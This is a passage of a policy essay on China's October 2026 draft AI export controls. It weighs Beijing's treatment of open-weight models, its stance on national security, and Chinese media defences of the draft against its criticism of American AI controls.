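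Other analysts expected tighter limits. After the Shanghai conference, Trivium China (2026) read Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing would give AI safety higher priority and might impose stronger controls on new open-source releases and the distribution of weights. In a podcast the same month, Trivium China described Beijing as restricting the spread of its models abroad just as Washington was restricting their entry. Tan thought limits on the best models would follow logically from Xi's strategy of treating AI as a national resource. Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear but would not take every future release for granted.

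The October draft was milder than Trivium China had forecast, and for open weights it came close to the lightest option that officials had reportedly discussed in July. The forecast could still prove right, because the ministries also created the procedure that stronger controls would need. Webster's view fits the draft best. Officials prohibited the export of the most dangerous tools and made open releases easy, but did not say what they would do about an open model that was itself a dangerous tool.

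### The objection applied to Beijing's own rules

In July, Xi told other governments not to overstretch the concept of national security in AI. Three months later, the Global Times called China's draft export controls a "necessary step" to protect national security. Five days after publishing the draft, the Commerce Ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports.

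China's defense of its draft controls does not quite contradict its criticism of American ones, since a government can consistently support narrow controls and oppose broad ones. The Chinese draft names no country or company and leaves most AI technology free to export. American officials, by contrast, openly use chip controls to hold back Chinese AI, and the sanctions under discussion would have punished particular companies.

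Yuyuan Tantian made this case at length, claiming that China applies objective and non-discriminatory technical standards to exports. It contrasted this approach with a January 2025 American framework that sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them with advanced chips and some model weights, and with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a coalition of democracies to control the AI supply chain.

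But the ministry also promised extra help with technology exports among members of WAICO, which has no Western founding members. Yuyuan Tantian mentions this preference in the same article but doesn't seem to notice that it divides countries by membership of a group. The help still favors members, though less than the American framework favored allies, because it is limited to training, sharing technology and writing rules.

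Yuyuan Tantian also defended the controls with a version of the Western argument against closed models. It wrote that the American approach assumes powerful AI is safe only in a few hands, but that testing a model costs far less than training one, and open weights let researchers everywhere reproduce safety problems and build tools to fix them. This is a sensible argument for outside testing, but it gives little support to export controls. It would also support the mandatory tests that Amodei has proposed, since a government can run those without being a leading developer.

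Chinese commentators have not asked who gains from the draft, although they constantly asked this about American proposals. The complaint about compliance costs that the Global Times printed in September also applies to the draft. A small Chinese start-up that has to work out whether it is exporting any of 23 listed technologies is at a disadvantage against Alibaba, which has a legal department to do this. Yuyuan Tantian instead praised the numerical thresholds for sparing companies guesswork, an argument that supporters of SB 1047 might also have made.

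It also reported, as a point in its favour, that leading companies had helped to evaluate the draft. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who joined the discussions said that the text incorporated many of the companies' concerns and suggestions. A Chinese newspaper would probably have called this regulatory capture if OpenAI had done it in Washington. Consultation alone doesn't prove capture, and the easy terms for open releases may be good policy, but the same standard should apply to both governments.

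Beijing's treatment of open weights is more consistent than its treatment of national security. Its media accuse Washington of wanting to shut out open models, and its draft export controls let developers release them almost freely. This consistency has been easy to maintain so far, because Beijing has not publicly refused a release. If it ever withheld a licence from an open model it considered too dangerous, it would be accepting that a government may block a release on safety grounds, which is the power Anthropic wanted Washington to have.
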